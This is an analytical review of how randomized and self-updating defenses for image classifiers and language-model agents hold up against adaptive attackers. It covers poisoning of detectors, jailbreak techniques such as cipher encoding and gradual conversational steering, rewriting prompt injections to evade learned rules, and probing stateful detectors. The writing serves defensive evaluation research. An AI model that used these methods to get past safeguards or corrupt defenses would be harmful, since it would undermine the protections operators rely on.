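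One study measured how randomness affects robustness to repeated tries in randomized smoothing, a defense that adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. The study classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. The randomized version was less robust to repeated tries than the fixed one at every size, including the 100 copies per vote that the method's designers had used.

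This comparison assumes the attacker resubmits the same image. An attacker facing the fixed version could alter the image slightly between tries to find one that the fixed noise handles badly, so the fixed version's real advantage may be smaller.

Randomness also helps an attacker who needs a malicious file to get through only once, but hinders one who needs the same file to work every time. In one of Rashid and Such's tests on Windows programs, files that had evaded StratDef did so again in 53% of repeated tries on average, compared with 100% for the other defenses. A file with a 53% chance per try would still have about a 98% chance of getting through at least once in five tries.

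Language models usually generate text partly at random, so repeated tries matter even when developers add no other randomness. This may be why about a third of the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed failed against the same model they had worked on before. Testing each attack once would miss some that work on a second or third try.

### A weaker attack signal

Fixing the random numbers also shows how much a defense's score depends on randomness when the attacker has white-box access. For randomized smoothing, Lucas and colleagues found that fixing the noise made no difference once each vote used about five noisy copies of the input. A defense that cleans images with an energy-based model, which scores how closely an image resembles the training data, was nearly as robust with fixed noise as with random noise.

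DiffPure, a defense that purifies inputs with a diffusion model, had 88% robust accuracy with random noise and 67% with the same noise pattern every time. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three matched the randomized version.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning process. The other 21 points are harder to explain. Alternating between two patterns hides almost nothing from an attacker who knows both, yet it recovered 16 of those points. The alteration now has to work with both patterns, which is harder, and the attack's gradient also switches back and forth between steps. Either could explain the gain, and the experiment can't separate them. DiffPure's much lower scores in *ADBM* suggest that a weak attack accounts for much of the 88%, although the settings may have differed.

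In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five randomized defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. They used only one random draw per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps. The attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against the defense that resizes and pads images at random, 200 gradient calculations were enough, while the earlier attack had used 30,000. Each step used a new random draw, so the attack averaged over the randomness over successive steps.

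Averaging gradients over several random draws at each step became useful when the randomness was stronger. Against randomized smoothing with heavy noise, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while an attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%. Both attacks used the same number of gradient calculations.

Stronger randomness creates a different problem. It lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so developers retrain the classifier on randomly transformed images until it can cope. But if F is the classifier and t_θ is a random transformation, a classifier that copes perfectly satisfies

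F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ

and behaves as though the defense weren't there.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with single-number inputs, centered on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The original classifier uses only the sign. The defense adds random noise with an average of 1, and retraining moves the boundary between the classes from 0 to 1 to compensate. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift each input by 0.5, their formulas give the following results.

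| Version | Correct before the attack | Correct before and after | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, original boundary | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, adjusted boundary | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Adjusted boundary, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, the share of initially correct inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. By that measure, adding noise helps, retraining removes some of the benefit, and voting removes the rest. But adding noise also lowers the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly both before and after the attack, from 69.1% to 60.9%. The last column rises only because the noise causes many errors before the attack begins, and the column leaves those inputs out.

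A defense that applies up to six random transformations to photographs showed a similar tradeoff. Retraining raised ordinary accuracy above 90%, but attack success also rose to nearly 100%.

### What fresh secret randomness can protect

Randomness can still stop an attacker who gets few tries and knows little about the defense. With p = 0.99, an image has only about a 3% chance of getting through in three tries. Gao and colleagues add that noise makes it hard to find a reliable attack with few queries. With more queries, an attacker may be able to work out which transformations the defense uses and average over them on a private copy, unless the set changes over time.

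Some mathematical certificates also depend on fresh randomness. Randomized smoothing can certify that no alteration within a certain distance will change the most likely label under random noise. The certificate relies on an estimate of how often each label occurs. Lucas and colleagues point out that a fixed set of noise patterns no longer gives a valid estimate once the attacker knows them, because the attacker can search for an alteration that beats those particular patterns. In their experiments, knowing the patterns gave the attacker almost no advantage when each vote used at least five noisy copies, but this result doesn't restore the certificate.

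Private randomness can also make an attacker's preparation less useful, as in the defense by Chen and colleagues that retrains from scratch for each batch. Amich and Eshete tested how much preparation an attacker loses when Morphence replaces all ten models in its pool. They built attack images by querying the first pool, then tried the successful ones on the next four pools. About 87% of these images failed on handwritten digits, but only about 21% failed on CIFAR-10. The experiment doesn't show how many more queries the attacker would have needed to make the failed images work again.

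A replacement also has to come before the attacker finishes. Rashid and Such sent Morphence the same program thousands of times and used changes in the answer to estimate that the pool expired after at most about 1,000 queries. An attacker who needs 150 queries can finish well before then. Rashid and Such recommend that changes not depend only on what users do. Evans and colleagues had raised a similar concern about systems that choose a new secret after every crash, since an attacker may find a probe that doesn't cause a crash. A learning defense can't avoid this dependence entirely, because the attacker's inputs help determine when and how it changes.

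## What if the attacker aims at the learning process itself?

In the update rule s_(t+1) = U(s_t, o_t), an attacker can't edit the defense state s_t but supplies part of the observation o_t. The attacker can therefore poison the defense, which means sending an input for its effect on the next state, even if the input achieves nothing when it arrives. A fixed defense isn't exposed to poisoning because its state never changes.

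A poisoner may want to open a gap for a later attack, or to make the defense block so much legitimate work that its owners turn it off. Le and colleagues' Self-Evolving Defense accidentally blocked some harmless tasks when mistaken verdicts from its judge led to bad rules. If a defense has limited memory, an attacker might also flood it with junk until it drops useful lessons. Or the attacker might probe the memory to learn what it contains. This doesn't corrupt the defense, but it makes the next attack easier to design.

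An evaluator who only counts blocked attacks would miss attacks on the learning process. Suppose an attacker sends 99 harmless messages that gradually loosen a filter, then one harmful message that gets through. If every message counts as an attempt, the attack success rate is 1%, even though the attacker achieved their goal. A filter tricked into refusing everything would also get a perfect score, because it would block every attack along with every legitimate message.

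### Slow contamination of anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag activity that deviates from it. Normal activity changes over time, so operators keep retraining the detector on recent data, some of which may come from an attacker.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that exploits this in a detector for large computer networks. The detector measures the traffic on every link and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation. Traffic that doesn't fit these patterns sets off an alarm. The attacker controls one node and plans to flood a route next week. This week, the attacker adds irregular extra traffic along that route. The detector then learns to treat large swings on the route as normal, and the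 flood no longer stands out.

In tests on data from a 12-node network, the detector missed 4% of these floods after training on clean traffic, but 24% when the attacker had raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%. In a slower version, called "Boiling Frog", the attacker raised the volume by 5% a week for three weeks and then had a 50% chance of evading detection. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a later paper by the same group, evaluated poisoning techniques against this kind of detector and developed a countermeasure.

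Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much data such an attack needs. Their detector keeps the average c of past data points and accepts a new point x as normal if it lies within a distance r of c. In one version, the detector has a fixed memory of n points and updates the average after each accepted point:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious point A that is too far from its center c. The best input at each step is on the line from c to A at distance r from c, the farthest the detector will accept. Each input moves the center by r/n. If A starts 6r from the center, the center has to move 5r, which takes 5n inputs. With n = 1,000, that is 5,000 inputs.

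A detector that keeps all its past data is much harder to move, because each new point counts for less as the total grows. Moving its center by k times r takes about n(e^k − 1) inputs, or roughly 147,000 in the same example. But the detector also adjusts more and more slowly to real changes in normal activity, and adjusting to those changes is the reason for learning online.

These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. If the attacker sends only a share ν, ordinary points keep pulling the center back, and it settles on average where the two pulls balance, at a distance of

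r × ν/(1 − ν)

from its starting point. With 10% of the traffic, the attacker can move the center by only about 0.11r, however long the attack lasts. With half the traffic, the limit is r. This holds only while the detector accepts all the ordinary points. Once the center has moved far enough, the detector starts to reject some of them, and they stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also derived a limit on the attacker's gain for the case where the false alarm rate has a cap. Their experiments with real web traffic and exploits agreed closely with the theory.

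### How much access does a poisoner need?

Image classifiers can also learn from the images that users submit. Test-time adaptation updates a classifier on unlabeled inputs to handle new conditions, such as snow or blur. It is meant to improve accuracy, not security, but some of its methods closely resemble the defenses that adjust a classifier while it is in use. One method, TENT, makes the model more confident in its predictions, much as DENT does, but keeps the changes for later batches.

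*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) attacks six test-time adaptation methods. All six recalculate the network's batch normalization from the current batch, so they measure each image's internal signals relative to the batch average. An attacker who submits one image can therefore change how the network processes other people's images in the same batch without altering them. Suppose nine images in a batch of ten have an average signal of 5, and one of those nine has a signal of 6. If the tenth image also has a signal of 5, the 6 is one point above the batch average. If an attacker submits a tenth image with a signal of 25, the average rises to 7, and the 6 is one point below it.

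In batches of 200 images from ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs, ten malicious images made the classifier give a chosen victim image a chosen wrong label in at least 92.8% of trials. On CIFAR-10-C, a similar set of smaller images, ten malicious images succeeded in only about a quarter of trials, and forty in at least 82.9%. Wu and colleagues also designed a version meant to keep the other images' labels correct. With forty malicious images, it still succeeded in more than 75% of trials, and accuracy on the other images fell by only about 2%, so someone monitoring overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

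The attacker in these experiments knew the model's current weights and could read every other image in the batch. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that such access is unrealistic and may have exaggerated the danger. Customers of a cloud service normally can't see one another's images or the model's weights, which change on the company's servers. It also argues that malicious images tailored to one batch may spoil only that batch's predictions, without corrupting what the model learns.

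Their attacker knows the model's original weights but not its current ones, and sees only the answers to the attacker's own queries. The malicious images arrive in separate batches among the ordinary ones, so they can harm other users only through lasting changes to the model. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack by Wu and colleagues, adapted to these rules, raised the average error on ordinary images across seven adaptation methods from 18.3% to only 20.1%.

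Su and colleagues then built stronger attacks under the same rules. The attacker trains a copy of the model on the original model's answers and uses the copy to design the next malicious images. These images must resemble ordinary ones in the network's early layers, so that what the model learns from them carries over to other people's images. One attack makes the model as uncertain as possible while steering it away from the correct label. The table shows results for TENT, which both studies tested.

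| Attack on TENT | Attacker's share of inputs | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, full access | 20% | 10.5% | 27.0% |
| Original attack, restricted access | 50% | 19.7% | 26.0% |
| New attack, restricted access | 10% | 20.7% | 39.2% |
| New attack, restricted access | 20% | 20.4% | 62.2% |
| New attack, restricted access | 50% | 19.7% | 73.9% |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Wu and colleagues used less degraded images and a different network. Even so, the paper arguing that earlier work overstated the risk contains a very damaging attack that needs far less access. Knowing the current weights also mattered little. When Su and colleagues designed the malicious images on the live model instead of the copy, TENT's error was practically the same, at 73.6%.

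The case that earlier work overstated the risk is stronger for other adaptation methods. Even when the attacker controlled half the inputs, the new attacks raised the error of CoTTA, which averages its updates over time, from 16.5% to at most 18.1%. They raised the error of ROID, which keeps blending in the original model, from 16.4% to at most 19.1%. An attacker on a busy public service would probably control less than half the inputs. At 10%, the new attacks added at most 4.2 percentage points to the error of EATA and SAR, the two other methods tested at that level.

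Su and colleagues traced the difference to particular safeguards by adding them one at a time to a simple method that only makes predictions more confident. Under the uncertainty attack, that method's error was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for a model that didn't adapt. Excluding uncertain images from learning cut the error to 35.9%. Requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image cut it to 20.1%, and averaging updates over time cut it to 19.8%. The combined safeguards also kept the error near 20% under a second attack, which uses confident wrong labels to get past the first safeguard. However, neither attack was designed to beat slow averaging. Like an anomaly detector's long memory, averaging may only delay a patient attacker.

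An attack that is good at fooling a classifier isn't necessarily good at poisoning it. Images from AutoAttack raised TENT's error on other people's images to only 26.3%, and the better version of GMSA, which Chen and colleagues had designed for models that learn from a batch, raised it to 38.8%. A defense could therefore withstand both attacks on the attacker's own images and still be easy to poison. A test also needs to cover more than the content of each input, since Chen and colleagues weakened DENT by sorting images by label before submitting them.

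### Detectors that remember past queries

An attacker without access to a model's weights usually has to submit many slightly different versions of an image to find one that the model misclassifies. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting this search by storing past queries and comparing each new image with them. If the new image is too similar to a stored one, the detector acts, for example by rejecting the query or banning the account. This can interrupt an attack before it produces an adversarial example.

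This worked very well against attacks that ignored the memory. One detector, Blacklight, had stopped every attack its developers tried. But attackers can learn something from each rejection about what the detector considers similar. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) built attacks that use this information to keep their queries far enough apart while still making progress. They tested these attacks on four detectors, which stayed fully active throughout. For every combination of detector and dataset, at least one attack succeeded on 99% or more of the images.

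The attackers learned enough about the memory from the detector's responses, without corrupting the memory or reading it directly. The detector can't easily hide its responses, since a user has to receive some answer. It could count more images as similar, but would then reject more ordinary users who happen to submit similar images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch for a given rate of false alarms.

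Waiting for the detector to clear its memory was less promising for the attacker. Blacklight does this about once a day, so an attacker could make a little progress, wait for the reset and continue. Its developers estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years this way. That estimate doesn't cover an attacker who works around the memory instead of waiting for it to clear.

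### Rules written from missed attacks

Defenses for language-model agents can store lessons that are much more detailed than a list of past images. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAITLYN*, describe a system that checks the web pages, files and tool results an agent reads, using a library of 24 detection and hardening methods. After an attack gets through, the system tries to write a new detection rule:

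1. A language model receives a summary of the missed attacks, including their length and keywords, and some similar known attacks. It proposes up to three rules.
2. A program tests each rule. The rule has to match every missed attack in the group and may flag no more than one of five harmless samples.
3. A separate model reviews the rule and suggests changes. The process can repeat for up to five rounds.
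4. A final filter removes rules that are too broad.

In the main experiment, 59 of 77 runs produced no rule, and only four rules survived the final filter. With those four rules, the success rate of 200 new prompt injections fell from 77.0–79.5% to 38.5–39.5%, depending on the agent. Three attack families almost stopped working, but four others still succeeded in 83% to 100% of cases.

The system had learned from misses among half of the 200 attacks, so the lower rates combine familiar attacks with new ones. A separate experiment measured only detection, using attacks the system had not learned from. After nine rounds of attacks, one family per round, the share it detected had risen from 16% to 30%, with false alarms unchanged at 1.6%.

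Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who could read the four rules from the main experiment. They had a language model rewrite 113 attacks that the improved library had blocked. The model had up to five tries per attack and was told after each one whether the library had blocked the rewrite. Each rewrite had to keep the original target, such as a particular web address. In 50 cases the rules matched the target itself, so no permitted rewrite could evade them. Of the other 63 attacks, 38 (about 60%) got through. These figures describe only the detector, since no agent acted on the rewritten text.

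The researchers then gave the 38 successful rewrites back to CAITLYN. It added one rule, which caught all 38, and the false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. The system only accepts a rule if it matches every attack it was written to stop, so catching all 38 doesn't show that the rule would catch a new rewrite. The experiment ends after this update, before the attacker can respond. False alarms might also keep rising. If each further update added another 1.6 percentage points, five more would bring the rate to 10%.

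Since the defense builds new rules from missed attacks, an attacker could also try to influence those rules. For example, an attacker might write injections that closely resemble ordinary invoices, hoping the next rule will block real invoices too. The test on harmless samples offers limited protection. A rule that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary text would have about a 92% chance of flagging no more than one of five random samples. The reviewer and the final filter might catch such a rule, and some defenses can correct one later, as AgentAntibody does when users report false alarms. But Liang and colleagues did not test an attacker trying to produce bad rules.

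CAITLYN's other safeguards against misuse also have drawbacks. It waits at least an hour between attempts to write rules and makes at most ten a day, so that a burst of attacks can't run up enormous costs. But an attacker might use decoys to exhaust the day's attempts before sending the real attack. The library also holds at most 256 active rules and gradually retires unused ones, which keeps it manageable but could let an old technique work again.

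CAITLYN can upload attack samples and new rules to a central collection for other users. This sharing would spread protection faster, but any poisoned rule would spread just as fast. An attacker posing as an ordinary user could submit fabricated attacks that lead to excessive blocking, or rules written to let certain attacks through. Liang and colleagues keep sharing off by default, and a contributed rule must pass automated checks and a review by human experts before anyone else receives it.

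These precautions are sensible, but the case for them rests on argument, and the researchers leave a full test of a poisoning campaign to future research. They acknowledge that a plausible poisoned rule could get past the reviewers, and that someone who stole an operator's login could bypass the process entirely, but their threat model excludes both possibilities.

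## When does an adaptive attack understate a learning defense?

An attacker's inputs change a learning defense, which makes poisoning possible but can also hinder the attacker. A weak spot that took an hour to find may be gone when the attacker returns. A snapshot test leaves out this possibility, and it often gives the tester full knowledge of the defense's weights, stored rules and random numbers. An outsider attacking the live system usually has none of this information and may lose an account for trying too often. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries per scenario, which is reasonable against a filter that never changes, but a learning defense might have used many of those queries to improve.

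*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) makes a version of this argument for DENT, a defense that adjusts an image classifier to each batch before labeling it. DENT updates on every input, so "the attacker never hits the same defense twice". The update also always follows the attack, which gives the defense a "last move advantage". Later attacks showed that DENT gained little from this advantage, but a better defense might gain more.

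### Who moves last

Suppose a defender has two classifiers and an attacker can alter images with either stripes or dots. The table shows how often each attack succeeds in this invented example.

| | Stripes | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 70% |
| Classifier B | 60% | 20% |

If the defender chooses first, the attacker will use dots against A or stripes against B. The defender's best choice is then B, against which stripes succeed 60% of the time. If the attacker chooses first, the defender can use A against stripes and B against dots. The attacker's best choice is then dots, which succeed only 20% of the time. A defender who chooses first but can keep the choice secret can limit either attack to a 40% success rate by picking A with a probability of 40% and B with a probability of 60%.

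In general, let L(d, a) be the chance that attack a succeeds against defense d. The value of the game when the attacker chooses first is never higher than when the defender does:

max over a of [min over d of L(d, a)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of L(d, a)]

To see why, take any defense d_0 and any attack a_0. The best defense against a_0 does at least as well as d_0, and the best attack against d_0 does at least as well as a_0. Therefore

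min over d of L(d, a_0) ≤ L(d_0, a_0) ≤ max over a of L(d_0, a)

Since this holds for every pair, it holds for the attack that maximizes the left side and the defense that minimizes the right side.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, applied this inequality to classifiers that learn from a whole batch of attacked images before labeling them. In principle, such a defender can't do worse than one with a fixed model, because the learning procedure could ignore the batch. They also proved that the defender can sometimes do better. For any ε between 0 and 1/3, there are two-class problems in which every fixed model has an error rate of at least (1 − ε)/2 under attack, while a model that learns from the batch can keep its error rate to ε or less. With ε = 0.1, that is at least 45% against at most 10%. They constructed these problems for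 the proof, so the theorem doesn't show how large the advantage would be on real photographs.

They looked for an advantage on real images with a defense that repeats adversarial training for each batch and encourages the network to represent the training images and the attacked images in the same way. Under their strongest attack, this defense was 53.5% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.1% for adversarial training alone. But in their 2022 study, Chen and colleagues got 54.1% from the defense that retrains with new random numbers and apparently learns nothing from the attacked images. On handwritten digits, both defenses scored 94.3%. The training may have differed in other ways, but the close match suggests that much of the gain came from secret randomness, as in the 40% case above, and little from learning.

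The inequality also assumes that the defender can choose the best response to each attack. A real defense has a particular update rule, which turns attack a into defense U(a). An attacker who knows the rule can look for the attack that maximizes L(U(a), a), which can leave the defender worse off than if it had chosen first. A bad rule in the example might switch to B after detecting stripes and to A after detecting dots. The attacker would then use dots and succeed 70% of the time, when keeping B would have limited the attacker to 60%. This happened to RMC, which did worse under attack than the adversarially trained model it started from.

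Defenses with a lasting memory usually don't move last. Their state s_t is already set when attempt t arrives, and they learn from the attempt only afterwards, so someone with a new attack can still respond to what the defense has learned from old ones. The order-of-moves argument therefore applies to these defenses only to the extent that new attacks depend on old ones, as when an attacker refines a prompt step by step.

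### How much progress survives a change

Suppose an attack needs 300 queries' worth of progress to succeed, and the defense changes after every 100 queries. The attack always succeeds after 300 queries against a frozen copy of the defense, but the result against the live defense depends on how much of the attacker's progress survives each change. The table shows the attacker's progress just before each change.

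| Queries sent | Progress if half survives each change | Progress if 80% survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 150 | 180 |
| 300 | 175 | 244 |
| 400 | 187.5 | 295.2 |

If half the attacker's progress survives each change, progress approaches 200 but never reaches it, so the attack fails however long it continues. If 80% survives, the attacker keeps about 236 queries' worth of progress after the fourth change and needs another 64 queries. The attack then succeeds after about 464 queries, roughly 55% more than the snapshot test suggests.

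If the defense changes every m queries and a share ρ of progress survives, the attacker's progress just before a change approaches

m / (1 − ρ)

An attack that needs N queries' worth of progress can succeed only if this limit exceeds N or the attack finishes before the first change. In the example, the limit exceeds N only when ρ is above two thirds. Changing the defense every 50 queries raises that threshold to five sixths, so an attacker who keeps 80% could now reach at most 250 queries' worth of progress.

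A snapshot test measures N but not ρ, so nobody can tell from it whether it exaggerates the danger slightly or completely. A tester could estimate ρ by stopping an attack partway, letting the defense update, and counting how many queries the attack needs to recover its lost progress. Most existing studies instead test the simpler question of whether finished attacks still work after the defense changes, as Amich and Eshete did when Morphence replaced its pool of models.

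The example also relies on the defense changing on a schedule. A learning defense changes in response to the data it collects, and some defenses collect very little from failed attacks. The Self-Evolving Defense of Le and colleagues stores nothing from attempts that the agent refuses. If nobody else breaches the system, an attacker can make 300 failed attempts without changing it. Until the first success, the live defense is the same as a frozen copy, so a snapshot test with the same access and budget gives the right answer. A defense that also learns from failed attempts could interrupt the search, but it would give a poisoner more inputs to work with.

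### Patching after one example

*Rapid Response* measures how much less effective a known jailbreak becomes when developers update a defense quickly. Its benchmark assumes that a language model's provider can recognize a harmful answer only after sending it, perhaps because answers stream to users in real time. The provider sees a few successful examples of six jailbreak strategies, updates the defense, and then faces new attacks.

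Some of the new attacks use the same strategies, and others use altered versions to simulate an attacker's attempts to adapt. One strategy is to write the harmful request in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes, and the altered version uses Morse code. Another is to steer a conversation gradually toward a forbidden topic, and the altered version also encodes the user's messages.

The researchers compared five ways of updating the defense:

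- fine-tuning the classifier that screens incoming prompts
- having a language model write text patterns (regular expressions) that match the jailbreaks
- training a simple classifier on embeddings of the prompts
- showing the screening model the five known jailbreaks most similar to the new prompt
- adding a protective passage to the end of each user's prompt.

All five start with proliferation, in which a language model writes variants of each observed jailbreak that target other harmful requests. This turns a single example into as many as 1,000.

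Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it reduced attack success by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones, averaged over three target models. Most of this reduction depended on proliferation. Attacks across both sets succeeded 12% of the time on average without it, and about 1.3% with the full number of imitations. Text patterns did well on the same strategies but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones. Every method made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the increase from fine-tuning was very small.

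A snapshot test from the day before such an update would be badly out of date the day after, since very little of these attacks survived the change. But the researchers chose how to alter the attacks, such as by switching from one cipher to another. They didn't test an attacker who studied the updated defense and searched for a way around it. The paper acknowledges that attackers who know the update method may exploit its peculiarities, but leaves this question to later research. Its results show how much an old attack loses, but provide little evidence of how quickly an attacker can make up the loss.

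### Learning during the attack

Le and colleagues let attackers keep searching while the defense learned, starting from an empty memory. The attack programs AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming had a fixed number of queries for each harmful request. The table shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. The middle column gives the lowest rate among four other defenses that don't learn from their own failures.

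| Agent's model | Attack | No defense | Best other defense | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

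The main results come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the easiest of the three models to attack. On the other two models, the learning defense still had the lowest rates, but in two of the four cases it beat a defense called SafeHarbor by less than two points.

A second model call to check the agent's work doesn't fully explain the gains on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GuardAgent, another defense, used the same model to check each action against a fixed set of safety rules, and the attacks still succeeded on 87.8% and 47.4% of requests. Attack success also fell as the researchers added parts to the memory. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate was 42.3% when the agent could only look up past successful attacks, 28.1% when it also turned those attacks into general rules, and 17.8% when it also organized related rules into families. X-Teaming's success rate fell in the same order.

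Unlike these comparisons, the frozen control separates what the defense had already learned from what it learned later, so it shows how much a snapshot test would have missed. In the separate X-Teaming run with GLM-5.2, the attack's success rate was 13.4% with the memory frozen after 100 requests and 9.4% without freezing. An evaluator who tested only the frozen version would have overstated the attack's success rate by four percentage points.

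The effect on later requests was probably somewhat larger. The two percentages correspond to 43 and 30 successes out of 320 requests. Both versions of the defense could learn during the first 100 requests, so the difference of 13 successes should come from the remaining 220, where it is about six percentage points. But this was a single run, and chance could explain part of the difference.

Freezing the defense mattered much more when Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on an unfamiliar persuasion attack than it did in the X-Teaming run. Continued learning cut the persuasion attack's success rate by more than half. In the X-Teaming run, Membrane had already faced the same attack program 100 times before its memory was frozen, so it had less left to learn. A snapshot test therefore seems to understate a defense most when the attack is new to it and the attacker keeps using the same method.

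Neither of the programs that Le and colleagues used was designed to attack the memory. An attacker who knew about the memory could look for requests that match none of the stored rules, or for harmful behavior that the judge would miss. The second may be easier because the agent and the judge ran on the same model, so wording that hides the harm from one could also hide it from the other. An independent grader produced the reported success rates, so a blind spot shared by the agent and the judge would not by itself have kept successful attacks out of the results. But the programs weren't designed to exploit such a blind spot, and the researchers did not test how a better or more specialized judge would affect the defense.

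Continued learning also slightly lowered performance on harmless tasks. On those in AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, the average score was 66.9% without the memory, 64.7% with a frozen set of rules learned from attacks, and 63.1% when the defense kept learning during the harmless tasks. Testing a frozen copy can therefore understate how well the defense resists attacks and slightly overstate how well the agent serves ordinary users.

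### When people patch their own defenses

The records of Tensor Trust, an online game about breaking into accounts guarded by a language model, cover defenses that people updated while others were still attacking them. Players could read the full text of every attack on their account and the model's reply. The game locked a breached account for up to an hour, which gave the owner some time to respond.

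Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied batch learners) examined accounts whose owners changed the defense within a week of a family of attacks first breaking in. They compared later attacks on each account with attacks from the same family on other players during the same periods.

| Attacks included | Target | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
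| All later attacks from the same family | Breached account | 52% | 22% |
| All later attacks from the same family | Other players | 25% | 26% |
| Only breaches with attacks both before and after | Breached account | 54% | 24% |
| Only breaches with attacks both before and after | Other players | 30% | 28% |
| Exact text that caused the breach | Breached account | 86% | 36% |

The attacks remained about as effective against other players, so they hadn't simply stopped working. The same attack families still succeeded 55% of the time against breached accounts whose owners didn't change the defense. In their most careful comparison, the researchers estimate an improvement of 24.5 percentage points relative to other players, with a 95% interval of 13.3 to 36.2. That estimate is based on 203 breaches, and five attack families account for 45% of the weight.

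These records also give a rough idea of how much of an attack's effect survives a patch. The researchers grouped attacks into families by similarity of wording and repeated the comparison with looser and stricter definitions. Relative to other players, success fell by 47.4 points for exact copies of the original attack, 37.8 for very similar texts, 24.5 under the main definition, and 16.5 under the loosest one. The comparisons use somewhat different sets of breaches, but the pattern suggests that rewriting a prompt preserves more of its effect than resending it.

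The results show that changing the defense helped, but they don't show that the owners learned from the attack. Breached accounts had been about twice as vulnerable as others to the family of attacks that broke in, and after the change they were about as vulnerable as everyone else. A player who replaced the broken defense with a typical one, without reading the attack, could expect much the same improvement. Some players clearly did study the attack, since 42% of those who returned within a week tested the same family on their own defense. But the figures can't separate what these players gained from studying the attack from the benefit of having a different defense.

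### Attackers with their own copy

A defense that changes in use may still be predictable. If its developers have published the update rule, an attacker can run the rule on a private copy, make any number of attempts there, and send only the finished attack to the live system. A snapshot test that allows unlimited attempts is then realistic, because the failed attempts never reach the live defense.

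Chen and colleagues used this approach against RMC, without access to its random numbers or current state. Their 2021 paper also tested RMC against an attacker who could see the model after it had learned from 100 earlier attack images.

| Images | Static model | RMC, attacker simulates the updates | RMC, attacker sees the updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 39.6% | 16.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 87.7% | 58.8% | 0.1% |

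(These are robust accuracies, and RMC started from the adversarially trained static model in each row.)

The two tests of RMC may have differed in other ways, so the gap between the last two columns isn't a reliable measure of how much hiding the state helped. Still, it shows how badly a test could understate a defense by revealing a state that real attackers can't see. But the middle column shows that RMC did worse than the model it started from even with its state hidden, because the attacker could simulate the updates well enough.

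SAFER, a recent defense for image classifiers that adapt in use, has a similar limitation. It compares several views of each image and reduces the influence of those that the attack seems to have corrupted. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested it mainly with attack images made on a separate model. The paper also tried an attack designed for SAFER, but it claims robustness only against attackers who prepare their images on another model. According to the paper, attackers who know the defense remain an open problem for methods that rely on random changes to the image.

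Language-model agents are exposed to the same approach. Le and colleagues published their code and tested their system on openly available models, so an attacker with enough computing power could run a private copy of the whole system. The attacker could even train the copy's memory on popular jailbreaks to make it resemble the real one. The two memories would still differ because they would have learned from different attacks, so some prompts that work on the copy would fail on the live system. How many would fail depends on how similar the system's learned rules are after different attack histories. The researchers tested only attackers who query the live defense, so their results don't show how many prompts would fail.

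### Slow patches and unseen breaches

In the invented example, the defense changes every 100 queries. But if developers take a week to release an update and the attacker can send 300 queries in an afternoon, the attack finishes before the defense changes, and a snapshot test is accurate. *Rapid Response* points out that fast updates require more than a good learning method. A company also has to find new jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, for example by paying outsiders to report them, and to test and release changes quickly.

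In Tensor Trust, owners usually did not patch a breached defense promptly, mainly because many had stopped playing. Of the 12,531 breaches that Chen and colleagues counted, the owner changed the defense within an hour in 9%, within a day in 17%, and within a week in 21%. In 73% of cases, the owner did nothing in the game during the following week. The fall from 52% to 22% therefore describes a minority of accounts with attentive owners.

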